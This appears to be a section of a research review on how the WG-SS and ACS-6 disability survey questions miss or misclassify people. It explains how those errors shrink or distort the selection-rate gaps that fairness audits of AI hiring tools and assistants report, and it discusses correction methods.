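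Even so, the question set is a poor tool for auditing, say, a mental health chatbot if the questions intended for these people identify fewer than half of them. The cut-off explains most of the problem. Another 56% of the group reported "some difficulty" remembering or concentrating, so if the cut-off had included that answer, that one question would have identified 90% of them.

### How far the two question sets agree

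*Measuring Disability* (Weeks, Dahlhamer, Madans and colleagues, 2021) compared the two sets for the National Center for Health Statistics, using the health survey's 2011 and 2012 interviews, in which the same people answered both. About twice as many adults counted as disabled under the ACS-6 as under the WG-SS, and this was true in every subgroup examined. People who reported "a lot of difficulty" on the WG-SS nearly always said yes on the ACS-6. The extra people came largely from those who reported "some difficulty", so the ACS-6 group varied more in how well its members functioned.

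Weeks and colleagues also describe overall agreement between the two measures as high. It is, but this is weak evidence that the measures identify the same people as disabled, because most people are not disabled on either one. *The First Use of the Washington Group Short Set* (Saito, Imahashi and Yamaki, 2024) compared the WG-SS with a general question that Japan has used since 1989: "Does your health condition affect your daily life?" In a Japanese survey of 32,212 people aged six and over, 3,453 counted as disabled on the WG-SS and 4,218 on the general question. The two measures gave the same result for 88% of people, but they would have agreed for about 79% even if they were unrelated. Only 1,840 people counted as disabled on both, so the WG-SS identified 44% of those who said that their health affected their daily life.

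For an audit, it matters more that two sets of questions identify the same disabled people than that they agree across all respondents. Using the same 2011 and 2012 interviews, Landes, Swenor and Vaitsiakhovich (2023) found in *Counting disability in the National Health Interview Survey and its consequence* that the WG-SS counted fewer than half of the people who reported a disability on the ACS-6. It mainly counted those with more than one type of disability and left out many with only one.

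The researchers then linked the interviews to death records through 2019 and found that the WG-SS overstated how much higher the risk of death was for disabled people. To see how this can happen, suppose that the ACS-6 counts 100 people as disabled, 60 with one type of difficulty and 40 with several. During the study, 6 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 die, so the group's death rate is 16%. If the WG-SS counts only the 40 as disabled, the death rate for disabled people becomes 25%, and the other 60 are counted as nondisabled in the comparison group.

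Calling the higher figure an overestimate assumes that the ACS-6 identifies the right group. A researcher studying people with several disabilities would consider 25% correct, but it would be wrong to use that figure to describe everyone with a disability.

Undercounting disabled people can either exaggerate or understate their disadvantage. Hall and her co-authors argued in 2022 that surveys using the WG-SS probably understate how often disabled people are shut out of work and education, because these questions miss many people with mental illness, who are often excluded from both.

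### Does the WG-SS find severe disability?

The National Center for Health Statistics wrote in its guidance on testing the WG-SS that if someone in a wheelchair reports no difficulty walking, "something is not right". Goddard and Hall checked how often this happens in *Limitations of the Washington Group Short Set* (2025). Between 2010 and 2018, 12,851 respondents to the National Health Interview Survey said that they used equipment or received help with walking, climbing steps or moving around. On the WG-SS question about walking, 27% of them reported no difficulty and another 27% reported some difficulty, so 54% fell below the recommended cut-off.

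Goddard and Hall also looked separately at people who relied on a single type of help. The share who fell below the cut-off was 66% among those who used a cane, 50% among those helped by another person, 49% among those with a walker and 25% among those in a wheelchair. Cane users account for more than four-fifths of these misses, and many of them may really have only some difficulty. The wheelchair figure is harder to explain, although it comes from only 212 people.

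Interviewers for the same survey also asked whether people were blind or deaf. Of the 642 respondents who said they were blind, 26% reported only some difficulty on the WG-SS question about seeing, and 9% reported none. Of the 375 who said they were deaf, 28% reported some difficulty hearing and 16% reported none. The blind respondents' answers are especially puzzling because all of them had also said they had trouble seeing even with glasses. The answers about deafness may partly reflect a difference in wording, since the question that identified deaf people was about hearing without a hearing aid, while the WG-SS question is about hearing with one.

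In *Letter to the Editor*, Madans, Mont and Goodman (2025), writing from the Washington Group's side, criticized applying the survey questions to blindness and deafness and suggested changes to the method.

These tests also examine one question at a time, so they understate how many disabled people the full WG-SS identifies. A wheelchair user who reports no difficulty walking still counts as disabled if she reports a lot of difficulty washing or dressing. Another Japanese study, *Characteristics of the Washington Group Short Set in Assessing Functional Difficulty* (Saito and Imahashi, 2025), can be used to estimate how many people missed by one question are identified by the others. It included only people with a single impairment of vision, hearing or the legs, recorded on a government disability certificate, which requires a doctor to assess the type and severity of the impairment.

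| Certified impairment | People | Below the cut-off on the matching question | Not counted by any of the six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, severe | 153 | 9% | 5.9% |
| Vision, mild | 36 | 25% | 16.7% |
| Hearing, severe | 94 | 31% | 20.2% |
| Hearing, mild | 146 | 55% | 39.0% |
| Legs, severe | 204 | 34% | 28.9% |
| Legs, mild | 430 | 57% | 54.0% |

The other five questions recovered between about 3 and 16 percentage points. If the American results followed a similar pattern, the full WG-SS would still miss many blind people, deaf people and wheelchair users, though fewer than the single questions do.

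The table also gives the Washington Group some support, because in all three types of impairment the set was much more likely to count people with severe impairments than people with mild ones. Some of the "mild" group might not call themselves disabled, since a person can qualify for a leg certificate by having one leg more than 5 centimeters shorter than the other. But "mild" hearing impairment in the Japanese system usually means being unable to hear sounds quieter than 70 decibels in either ear, which is a serious problem for anyone using a voice assistant. The WG-SS also missed a fifth of people with severe hearing impairment and more than a quarter of those with severe leg impairment.

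About three-quarters of these people were 65 or older, so the figures may not hold for job applicants. Many, particularly in the vision group, had someone help with the questionnaire or answer it for them. But the certificate has an advantage over the American reference measures because it does not depend on the person's own description.

### Checking the answers against clinical tests

None of these studies reports how many people a question set wrongly counts as disabled. Boggs, Kuper and colleagues (2022) could measure this in *Exploring the Use of Washington Group Questions* because they had clinical results for people with and without impairments. They combined surveys from Cameroon, Chile, India, the Gambia and Turkey, with 19,951 participants in all. Staff tested people's sight and hearing, and physiotherapists examined those who reported problems with movement. The researchers compared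 each result with the person's answer to the matching Washington Group question. The ranges below cover three countries for each activity and use moderate or worse impairment as the reference.

| Question | Sensitivity, "some difficulty" or more | Specificity, "some difficulty" or more | Sensitivity, "a lot of difficulty" or more | Specificity, "a lot of difficulty" or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
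| Seeing | 70–85% | 77–80% | 11–39% | 99% |
| Hearing | 66–83% | 65–90% | 20–50% | 98–99.6% |
| Walking | 68–84% | 76–86% | 33–62% | 97.6–98.6% |

At the recommended cut-off, the questions missed most people with a moderate or worse impairment in nearly every survey, though they wrongly counted almost nobody without one. The lower cut-off identified most people with such an impairment but also counted many people without one.

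The Indian results for seeing show how large this trade-off can be. Of 3,451 people, 119 had moderate or worse vision impairment. Counting anyone with at least some difficulty identified about 101 of the 119, but also included more than 750 people with better sight. Raising the cut-off to "a lot of difficulty" reduced the number of these others to just over 40, but identified only about 46 of the 119. If an auditor used the lower cut-off, only about one in eight people in the disabled group would have moderate or worse vision impairment. Some of the others had milder vision problems, but most did not have even a mild impairment of distance vision.

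Survey questions identify very few people with some impairments. In the Gambia, the question about seeing identified only 39% of people who could not read small print at 40 centimeters, even when an answer of "some difficulty" counted as a disability. At the recommended cut-off, it identified 3%. Someone testing an app with small text would therefore learn little from this question about which users can read the text.

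The question about remembering and concentrating had the opposite problem of flagging too many people. In a Chilean sample of people aged 50 and over, 82% of those who passed a short cognitive test reported at least some difficulty. But this brief screening test may have missed real problems, and a person can have trouble concentrating without failing a memory test.

The same caution applies to clinical tests in general. They measure impairment in the body, while the Washington Group questions cover difficulty in doing things. A person with moderate hearing loss who lives in a quiet place and talks mostly to family may have no difficulty to report. Boggs and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement between the two methods may arise because they measure different things.

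### The Washington Group's defense

The Washington Group accepts that its short set of questions misses people. Hall and colleagues reported in 2022 that the group itself notes that the set misses about half of people with psychosocial disabilities in the United States, and that the set's developers said finding everyone would take many more questions. Madans and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the aim was to identify "the majority" of people at greater risk of restricted participation. Mont and colleagues add that the set had to be short and easy to use because the group designed it for censuses. Critics who compare it with a full count are therefore judging it by a standard its designers did not set.

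In a 2021 interview, Madans gave a reason for the high cut-off. Far more people have mild vision problems than are blind, so if a measure puts both in one group, visually impaired people will appear to be doing well on average, even if blind people are not. In the invented hiring example, the wider group hid the problem in the same way.

This is a good argument for reporting severe difficulty separately, but not for leaving everyone else out of the disabled group. The WG-SS has four possible answers, so an audit can report severe difficulty separately and still count the others as disabled, which Weeks and colleagues consider an advantage. The argument also assumes that the narrow group includes the people with severe limitations, but about a third of the blind respondents in the American survey were not in it.

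Much of the dispute is about the cut-off. One study covered by the review *Monitoring and evaluation of health disparities for people with disability* estimated that 14.1% of people were disabled when "some difficulty" counted and 2.6% when only "a lot of difficulty" did. In the 2022 Kansas study, lowering the cut-off would have included nine-tenths of the people the WG-SS missed. This supports the Washington Group's view that the questions can serve different purposes. But among the Americans who used equipment or had help to get around, a lower cut-off would have included only half of those missed. The rest had reported no difficulty walking, so no cut-off would have included them on that question.

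The critics would rather ask about disability more broadly. In *Counting everyone*, Hall, Goddard and colleagues (2024) argue for more inclusive questions in federal surveys. In *The Disability Mismatch*, Landes, Swenor and colleagues (2025) examined a general question about disability status in a survey of 2,169 adults. The survey was nationally representative, which answers the objection that earlier evidence came from volunteers. Landes and colleagues argue that some disabled people have none of the six functional limitations that many federal surveys ask about. If so, lowering the cut-off would still miss some of them.

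General questions miss people too. In the Japanese survey of 32,212 people, 47% of those whom the WG-SS counted as disabled answered no when asked whether their health affected their daily life. Among people aged 60 to 79, the WG-SS counted only 63% as many people as the general question, but among those aged 6 to 19 it counted 23% more. Saito and colleagues suggest that children with difficulties may not feel that their health affects their lives because parents, teachers and services support them. An adult who manages well with help at home might also answer no, but then have to complete an automated assessment alone.

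## Why can the same person be counted in one survey and not in another?

For many people with multiple sclerosis, symptoms flare up and then ease. A woman with the disease might walk normally for months and then spend three weeks unable to climb stairs. If a survey asks whether she has difficulty walking, she can truthfully answer "no difficulty" if she thinks about today, "some difficulty" if she averages the year, or "cannot do at all" if she thinks about her last relapse. Only the last answer would count her as disabled at the recommended WG-SS cut-off. Neither the WG-SS nor the ACS-6 specifies which period she should consider. Someone with bipolar disorder, who may concentrate poorly during episodes and normally between them, has the same problem.

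### How people choose between "some" and "a lot"

Survey researchers study such choices through cognitive interviews, in which people answer a question and then explain how they reached their answer. *Comparison of American Community Survey and Washington Group Disability Questions* (Miller, Vickers and Scanlon, 2021) describes the 43 interviews conducted by the National Center for Health Statistics. Each person filled in a paper form with one of the two question sets, for themselves and the rest of their household. An interviewer then asked why they gave each answer and which answer they would have chosen from the other set.

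People chose "no difficulty" when they had no limitation at all. Those who chose "some difficulty" had trouble with particular activities or in particular situations, while those who chose "a lot of difficulty" had frequent, widespread trouble. A 64-year-old who avoided driving at night on unfamiliar routes reported some difficulty seeing. The one person who reported a lot of difficulty seeing had failed a driver's license test.

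These answers mix how bad a difficulty is with how often it occurs. One respondent chose "some difficulty" because "some days my vision is better, other days it isn't." Another, who had arthritis, reported some difficulty dressing and bathing because it depended on whether they had taken their pain medicine that day. A person whose difficulty is severe but occasional therefore tends to choose "some difficulty," which falls below the recommended cut-off.

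People also took into account how well they had adapted. A woman with constant cloudiness in one eye chose "some difficulty" because she could still read a sheet of paper by pulling it closer. Others judged by what they considered normal. One man answered no to the ACS question about self-care for his 86-year-old mother. She washed and dressed slowly, but he attributed this to her age.

The questions about remembering and concentrating produced the least consistent answers. Some people thought of misplaced keys, others of unpaid bills, attention deficit disorder or learning disabilities. A woman who had lost some of her long-term memory in a car accident chose "some difficulty", and so did people who described ordinary forgetfulness. An auditor of a chatbot could not use this answer to tell the two apart.

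The interviews took place in one laboratory, and the researchers chose participants partly because someone in the household had a disability. No one in the sample had severe hearing problems, so the study has no evidence about how deaf people choose among the four answers.

### Conditions that come and go

If people's answers depend on how they have been lately, the answers should change over time. In *Disability items from the current population survey (2008-2015)*, Ward, Myers and colleagues (2017) linked repeated interviews with 721,178 people in a federal employment survey that uses the ACS-6. They found that 17% reported a disability at some point, but only 3% consistently reported the same set of disabilities. Hall and colleagues describe the same result differently, saying that more than half of the people who said yes to an ACS-6 question did so inconsistently over time. The 3% figure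 reflects a stricter test, because someone who reported trouble walking in one interview, and trouble walking and hearing in the next, would not be included despite counting as disabled both times.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the questions identify both people with permanent disabilities and people with temporary ones. They think measurement error does not fully explain why some people's answers changed, because those people differed demographically from people whose answers stayed the same. This is fairly weak evidence, since some groups may answer less consistently than others. Stronger evidence comes from Hall and colleagues, who report that people's answers changed along with their health.

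Because people's answers change over time, a survey can miss someone with a lasting condition and count someone with a short-lived problem. Suppose an app asks its 1,000 users twice, a year apart, whether they have serious difficulty with any everyday activity that day. Some users have constant difficulty. Others have a lasting condition that causes serious difficulty a third of the time. On any given day, 2% of the remaining users have a short-lived problem, such as a sprained ankle.

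| Users | Number | Yes in the first survey | Yes in both surveys | Yes at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant difficulty | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Difficulty a third of the time | 60 | 20 | 7 | 33 |
| No lasting difficulty | 900 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **78** | **47** | **109** |

The first survey misses 40 of the 100 people with a lasting condition and counts 18 people without one, for a total of 78. Measured against lasting disability, the question has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. The second survey also counts 78 people, so the totals don't show that many of them are different people. As in the employment survey, more than half of those who say yes at least once (62 of 109) do so only once.

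Whether the 18 are errors depends on the audit. A user with a sprained wrist has trouble typing that day, so a user test could reasonably include her. She becomes a false positive if the company still uses her answer to classify her as disabled a year later.

People's answers can change within weeks. In the Census Bureau's repeat interviews, Steinweg and colleagues found that 9.9% of people changed classification under the ACS-6. With the proposed questions, 6.6% changed at the recommended cut-off, and 19.3% changed when "some difficulty" counted as a disability. The index of inconsistency, which adjusts for the different sizes of the disabled groups, was 35.8 for the ACS-6 and about 43 for the proposed questions at either cut-off. The bureau treats these index values as moderate inconsistency. Lowering the cut-off brings in more people whose difficulties vary, but it doesn't make their classification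 steadier, because it can now change when they move between "no difficulty" and "some difficulty".

Long COVID adds to the problem because its symptoms often vary from day to day. *Comment on the Census Bureaus Proposal* (2023) cites an Urban Institute estimate that the ACS questions miss 40% of non-elderly adults whose long COVID symptoms significantly limit their daily activities. Some of these people may have been missed because they answered on a good day, others because their main symptom was fatigue, which neither question set asks about. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities, a coalition of US organizations, complained in *Census Bureau Proposed Changes to the 2025 American Community Survey Questions* (2023) that neither set records when a disability began or how long it has lasted. It asked the bureau to work on capturing episodic disabilities better.

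The Episodic Disability Questionnaire measures fluctuation directly. Its 35 items cover physical, cognitive and emotional symptoms, uncertainty about future health, day-to-day activities and social life. For each item, people rate how severe the problem is that day from 0 to 4 and say whether it has fluctuated over the past week. The questionnaire scores severity and fluctuation separately, so a person on a good day can report little difficulty and still report that the difficulty comes and goes.

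*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of the Episodic Disability Questionnaire (EDQ)* (Brown, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) tested the questionnaire with 104 women living with HIV in the United Kingdom. To check reliability, the study compared two sets of answers, typically 11 days apart, from 59 women who reported no change in their health. The severity and presence scores agreed fairly well, with coefficients between 0.70 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. But 51 of these women were having a good day both times and the other 8 a bad day both times, so the comparison can't show how much a score changes between good and bad days. A one-week window is also too short for a disease whose relapses come months apart.

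Other surveys ask how long a condition has lasted. *Transportation Patterns of Adults With Travel-Limiting Disabilities in Rural and Urban America* uses one of these and leaves out people whose condition has lasted less than six months. That rule would remove the people with sprained ankles in the invented example, but it would still miss anyone who reported no difficulty on a good day. The British survey used in *Disability and loneliness in the United Kingdom* first asks about any impairment, illness or disability that has lasted, or is likely to last, at least 12 months, and only then asks whether it causes substantial difficulties. The woman with multiple sclerosis could say yes to the first question even in a good month, but she would still have to decide how to answer the second.

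Surveying the same people repeatedly gives the most information. *Employment predictors of exit from work among workers with disabilities* uses an Australian survey that asks about disability in every round, and groups people by how much of the time they reported a disability, from under a quarter to three-quarters or more. An auditor with similar data could check whether a system works worse for people who are disabled some of the time than for those who always are.

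### Glasses, hearing aids and help from others

The WG-SS questions are about seeing "even if wearing glasses" and hearing "even if using a hearing aid", so people whose aids work well should report no difficulty. In the interviews Miller and colleagues describe, all but three people judged their eyesight with glasses on. But Young reports that in the Census Bureau's later, larger round of 419 interviews, people sometimes overlooked the "even if" part of both questions. Two people with the same hearing loss and the same hearing aid can therefore give different answers. The same person can also answer the two question sets differently, because the ACS-6 hearing question does not mention hearing aids.

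This may help explain why the proposed questions about hearing and seeing gave such unstable results in the repeat interviews. At the recommended cut-off, their indexes of inconsistency were 65.0 and 64.4, compared with 45.7 and 45.4 for the ACS-6. It can't be the whole explanation, since the ACS-6 question about seeing also mentions glasses. Miller and DeMaio had already found, in *Report of Cognitive Research on Proposed American Community Survey Disability Questions*, that naming hearing aids, glasses and crutches helped in some cases but not in others.

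The questions about walking and self-care do not mention aids or help, so respondents decide whether to take them into account. When answering for her son, who relied on crutches, one mother said yes to the ACS question about difficulty walking. But Hall and colleagues point out that people who never use stairs, or who already have the help they need with bathing and dressing, might report no difficulty. A wheelchair user in a step-free apartment could answer "no difficulty" and then "a lot of difficulty" after moving to a building with stairs, even though her body had not changed.

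Hall and colleagues argue that surveys must count people even when services keep their difficulties small, because those services need continued funding. The Washington Group designed its questions to find people at risk of exclusion. Good support lowers that risk, but only where it is available, and a person may not be able to use it in an automated interview.

### When someone else answers

In the ACS, one person can answer for a whole household. Miller and colleagues found that people answering for themselves drew on experiences such as pain or blurred vision, while people answering for others relied on what they could observe or what doctors and teachers had told them. One woman reported that her stepfather had some difficulty with self-care, but she was guessing from the pain he felt when standing. A grandmother chose "a lot of difficulty" hearing for a 10-year-old girl because the girl's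 loud television affected the rest of the household.

*Does who responds matter* (Beuoy and Goddard, 2025) examined the effect of proxies, people who answer on someone else's behalf, in the National Health Interview Survey from 2010 to 2018. Of the 1,940 adults with a proxy, 54.3% counted as disabled on the WG-SS at its recommended cut-off, compared with 10.3% of those who answered for themselves. Beuoy and Goddard report that people with a proxy were still 4.48 times as likely to be classified as disabled after adjustment for age, general health, employment and other characteristics.

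That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood unless the outcome is rare. Multiplying the odds by 4.48 raises a 10.3% chance of counting as disabled to about 34%, which is 3.3 times as high.

Even the smaller figure does not show that proxies exaggerate. The survey allowed a proxy only when an adult was physically or mentally unable to respond, and those adults are much more likely to be disabled. Adjusting for age and general health probably removes only part of that difference. Beuoy and Goddard acknowledge that they can't establish cause, and propose experiments that randomly assign people to answer for themselves or through a proxy.

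Whether proxies report too few or too many difficulties may depend on how visible the difficulty is. Beuoy and Goddard cite an earlier study in which proxies reported too few sensory and mental health limitations among adults under 65, but too many difficulties with basic daily activities among older people. The Census Bureau also checked whether answers changed more when a different household member took the repeat interview. It gained "no meaningful insights", though the respondent changed in only 8.4% of cases.

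### Stigma and the purpose of the survey

Beuoy and Goddard also consider the opposite explanation for the gap between proxies' answers and people's own, that people who answer for themselves report too little. Some may be ashamed of a limitation or unaware of it. In Nepal, according to research they cite, people often conceal a disability to avoid exclusion or protect their family's reputation. But Beuoy and Goddard note that researchers have done little to find out how much stigma contributes to the gap.

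How a survey asks about disability can also affect who is counted. *Understanding disability from a secondary data lens perspective* identifies 137 questions related to disability in 32 British surveys. One question asks people whether they consider themselves disabled, and another asks whether a long-standing illness or disability affects the kind of paid work they might do. A man who controls his bipolar disorder with medication, but avoids night shifts because they could trigger an episode, might say no to the first and yes to the second.

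He might also mention the disorder in a survey about disability but not in one about transport or on a job application, where he may fear that the answer will count against him. This seems likely, but none of these studies asked similar people the same question with different stated purposes, so they can't show how large the effect is.

### Asking once, at sign-up

A company that asks about disability only when people create an account applies one day's answer to everything they do afterward. Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis signs up for a voice assistant in a good month and reports no difficulty. If a relapse later slurs her speech and the assistant stops understanding her, an audit will count those failures as a nondisabled user's. If she signs up during the relapse, her many good months will make the assistant look better for disabled users than it is on their bad days. Asking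 again on the day of a user test would avoid both mistakes. At sign-up, asking whether the difficulty comes and goes would at least show whose answers are likely to go out of date. Among people who choose "some difficulty," it would also help separate those with a mild, constant problem from those with a severe, occasional one.

The sign-up answer also describes how people function with their usual aids and help. A man who hears well with a hearing aid may report no difficulty and then miss half the questions in an automated interview because the aid won't connect to his computer. An auditor would need to know that he uses a hearing aid but couldn't learn this from his WG-SS answer alone.

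Parents and caregivers often set up accounts for other people, so the form should record who answered, as the Washington Group advises for surveys. The auditor can then check whether the result changes without answers given on a user's behalf, but should not drop those users from the audit, since they may include the people with the most severe disabilities.

Stigma is harder to deal with, because a "no" from someone who would rather not disclose a disability looks the same as any other "no". A "prefer not to answer" option would keep some of these people out of the nondisabled group. Others will still choose "no", and they can't change their answer once they have reason to trust the company if it never asks again.

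## How does a wrong count distort an audit's result?

A disabled applicant who answers "no" to a disability question is counted as nondisabled. If a hiring tool rejects that person, the rejection lowers the nondisabled group's selection rate and does not change the disabled group's rate. An auditor who knows how often a question makes such errors can correct the number of disabled applicants. The gap in selection rates is much harder to correct, because it depends on how often the tool selected the misclassified applicants.

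### When errors are unrelated to outcomes

Two proportions describe how accurate the auditor's groups are. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people counted as disabled who are actually disabled. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of people not counted as disabled who are actually nondisabled.

Let *D* be the true selection rate of disabled applicants and *N* that of nondisabled applicants. Suppose that, within each true group, the question's errors have nothing to do with the outcome. The disabled people it misses then advance at the same rate, *D*, as those it finds, and the nondisabled people it wrongly counts as disabled advance at rate *N*. Each of the auditor's groups is a mixture:

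rate of the group counted as disabled = PPV × *D* + (1 − PPV) × *N*

rate of everyone else = NPV × *N* + (1 − NPV) × *D*

Subtracting the disabled group's rate from the other rate and collecting terms gives

measured gap = (*N* − *D*) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

The multiplier, PPV + NPV − 1, is 1 when the survey question classifies everyone correctly and 0 when its answers are unrelated to disability. Between these values, the measured gap is smaller than the real one. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the same result for race, which American analysts often infer from surnames and addresses when they have no direct record of it. Their version assumes that, among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome is unrelated to their names.

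In a hypothetical audit, 10,000 people apply through a hiring tool, and 2,500 of them are disabled. The tool advances 40% of nondisabled applicants and 31% of disabled ones, so the true impact ratio is 0.775, below the four-fifths threshold. The auditor's question has a sensitivity of 0.57, as Hall and colleagues found for the WG-SS at its recommended cut-off, and a specificity of 0.98. The auditor therefore counts 1,425 of the disabled applicants as disabled, along with 150 of the nondisabled ones. The PPV is 1,425 / 1,575, or 0.905, and the NPV is 7,350 / 8,425, or 0.872. The multiplier is therefore 0.777, and the measured gap is 7 percentage points instead of the true 9. The measured rates are 31.9% and 38.9%, a ratio of 0.82, so the tool passes even though the question classified 88% of the applicants correctly.

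Identifying more of the disabled applicants improves the result only slowly. The measured ratio would be 0.85 with a sensitivity of 0.30, and still just above the threshold with a sensitivity of 0.80. Lowering the cut-off can even make the result worse. If a lower cut-off raised sensitivity to 0.95 but reduced specificity to 0.80, the group counted as disabled would include 1,500 nondisabled applicants alongside 2,375 disabled ones, and the measured ratio would rise to 0.87.

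The same question understates the gap more where disability is rarer, as it is among younger applicants. If only 500 of the 10,000 applicants were disabled, 40% of the people it counted as disabled would not be disabled, and the measured gap would be 58% of the true one.

The formula shrinks every gap by the same proportion, so the error in percentage points is largest where the tool is most unfair. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) reaches a similar result for models that predict people's group, and recommends trusting the resulting fairness figures only if the model performs well and the true disparity is small. An auditor can check the model's performance but can't know beforehand whether the disparity is small, because the audit is meant to measure it.

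### When the missed people fare differently

The disabled people a question misses may well differ from those it identifies. The next table uses the same applicants, question and 31% average for disabled applicants, but changes how the missed people fare.

| Group | People | Missed people advance at 31% | Missed people advance at 22% | Missed people advance at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, counted as disabled | 1,425 | 31.0% | 37.8% | 24.2% |
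| Disabled, missed | 1,075 | 31.0% | 22.0% | 40.0% |
| Nondisabled, counted as disabled | 150 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Nondisabled, counted as nondisabled | 7,350 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| **Measured disabled group** | **1,575** | **31.9%** | **38.0%** | **25.7%** |
| **Measured nondisabled group** | **8,425** | **38.9%** | **37.7%** | **40.0%** |
| **Measured ratio (true ratio 0.775)** | | **0.82** | **1.01** | **0.64** |

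In every case, 775 disabled applicants advance. If the missed people advance at 22%, they account for about 237 of the 775. That leaves about 538 among the 1,425 people the question identified, a rate of 37.8%. The audit shows disabled applicants doing slightly better than everyone else. Under New York City's rules, their impact ratio would be 1 and the other group's would be 0.99. If the missed people advance at 40%, the audit makes the tool look much worse than it is.

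An audit's result can depend much more on which people the question misses than on how many it misses. The question misses 1,075 people in all three cases, yet the ratio ranges from 0.64 to 1.01. When errors were unrelated to outcomes, raising sensitivity from 0.30 to 0.80 moved the ratio only from 0.85 to 0.80.

The direction of the error depends on the tool as well as the survey question. If a tool scores facial expressions, applicants with severe anxiety may fare worst. The WG-SS misses many people with mental illness, so the audit would understate the gap. If a tool shows its instructions in small print, applicants with a lot of difficulty seeing may fare worst, and the WG-SS is more likely to identify them. People with milder difficulty would do better and be counted as nondisabled, so the audit would overstate the gap, much as the WG-SS overstated disabled people's risk of death.

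Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both kinds of distortion in real data on race. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and assigned each the average car insurance premium for their age, sex and ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. When the researchers replaced reported race with race inferred from names and addresses, the measured gap rose to $3.42, although mixing the groups would by itself have reduced it to $1.71.

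The inference method tends to assign people to the largest racial group in their neighborhood, and premiums also vary by neighborhood, so its errors were related to premiums. Here, this more than canceled the shrinkage. Xin and colleagues expect mixing to affect any protected attribute that an audit misclassifies. Whether another effect outweighs it depends on the attribute.

The distortion can also differ between outcomes for the same people. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), one race classifier's estimates of the racial gap were off by an average of 6.6 points for voter turnout and neighborhood income, but by 24.5 points for party registration. An auditor who finds that a disability question gives the right gap in interview invitations therefore cannot assume that it will give the right gap in test scores.

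### Evidence from disability and employment

In economic studies of work and disability, whether people have a job may also affect whether they report a disability. In *Disability and Employment*, Kreider and Pepper (2002) used a survey of 12,652 Americans, most of them nearing retirement age. Among people who reported a health problem that limited their work, 29.5% had a job, compared with 76.5% of the others. This gap of 47 percentage points is far larger than the one in the hiring example.

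Kreider and Pepper asked how much of this gap would remain if some answers were wrong. Without assuming anything about who had answered wrongly, they could be sure that disabled people were less likely to work only if at least 88% of all answers were correct. They then assumed that certain people had answered accurately, including everyone who had a job, received disability benefits or reported no limitation. That left 6% of respondents whose answers might be wrong, and under these assumptions the true gap was between 30 and 47 points. When they also assumed that employment does not rise with age among people with the same disability status, the range narrowed to 33 to 40 points.

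The reported figure of 47 points lies outside that range, and Kreider and Pepper concluded that people without jobs tend to overreport disability. *Latent Work Disability and Reporting Bias*, an earlier analysis of the same survey using a different method, reached the same conclusion. Some people may cite a health problem because it is a more acceptable reason for being out of work.

However, Kreider and Pepper assumed that no disabled people had failed to report a limitation. The studies of the WG-SS and ACS-6 suggest that this happens often, although those questions are about everyday activities, not work. The 33-to-40-point range depends on that assumption, but the 88% figure does not, and it shows how quickly uncertainty about the answers can obscure even a very large gap.

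An auditor who surveys applicants after a hiring decision could get the same kind of overreporting if rejected applicants are more willing to report a disability. Asking on the application form removes this risk, but it gives people who fear discrimination a reason to say they have no disability.

### Correcting the count

The number of disabled applicants is easier to correct than the gap. The share of people counted as disabled comes from two sources, disabled people whom the question finds and nondisabled people whom it wrongly includes:

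counted share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (counted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented example, the question classified 15.75% of applicants as disabled. The corrected share is (0.1575 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.57 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.1375 / 0.55 = 0.25, the true share. This correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

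Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the correction works only if the error rates apply to the people in the audit. The sensitivity of 0.57 comes from a survey in which half the participants had a mental or chronic illness as their main condition. In an applicant pool with fewer such people, the sensitivity might be 0.75. A counted share of 15.75% would then mean that about 1,880 of 10,000 applicants were disabled, but an auditor who still used 0.57 would report 2,500.

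Error rates measured on few people also make the corrected figure imprecise. Edwards and colleagues applied the method to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the estimate of the test's specificity, which other researchers had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

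Even with a precise correction, the auditor in the example learns that about 1,075 of the 8,425 people counted as nondisabled are disabled, but not which ones or how many of them advanced.

### Correcting the gap

If errors are unrelated to outcomes, the auditor can reverse the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by PPV + NPV − 1. In the example, 7 / 0.777 gives the correct gap of 9 points. But if the missed people advance at 40%, the measured gap is 14.3 points, and dividing by 0.777 raises it to 18.4, about twice the true gap. If they advance at 22%, the corrected figure still shows disabled applicants slightly ahead. The correction makes the result worse in both cases, and the auditor could not tell this from the measured selection rates.

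Several recent methods make a similar assumption. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) corrects for uncertain group labels using the average error in each true group, which the analyst measures on a sample of people whose group is known. It assumes that, within each true group, the errors are unrelated to the other variables in the analysis. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) presents a way to train fairer models when some group labels are wrong. Its tests on tabular data created the errors by switching randomly chosen people to another group. The method outperformed the alternatives, but random switching ensures that the errors are unrelated to how people fare, so the tests can't show how well the method would work with errors from a disability question.

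A better correction uses error rates measured separately for each outcome, as in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, which covers medical studies comparing people with and without a disease. In the hiring example, if the disabled applicants the question misses advance at 22%, the question identifies 69% of the disabled applicants who advance but only 51% of those the tool rejects. Correcting each group's count with its own error rates gives 775 disabled people among those who advanced and 1,725 among those rejected. The selection rate for disabled applicants is then 775 / 2,500, or 31%, which is the true rate.

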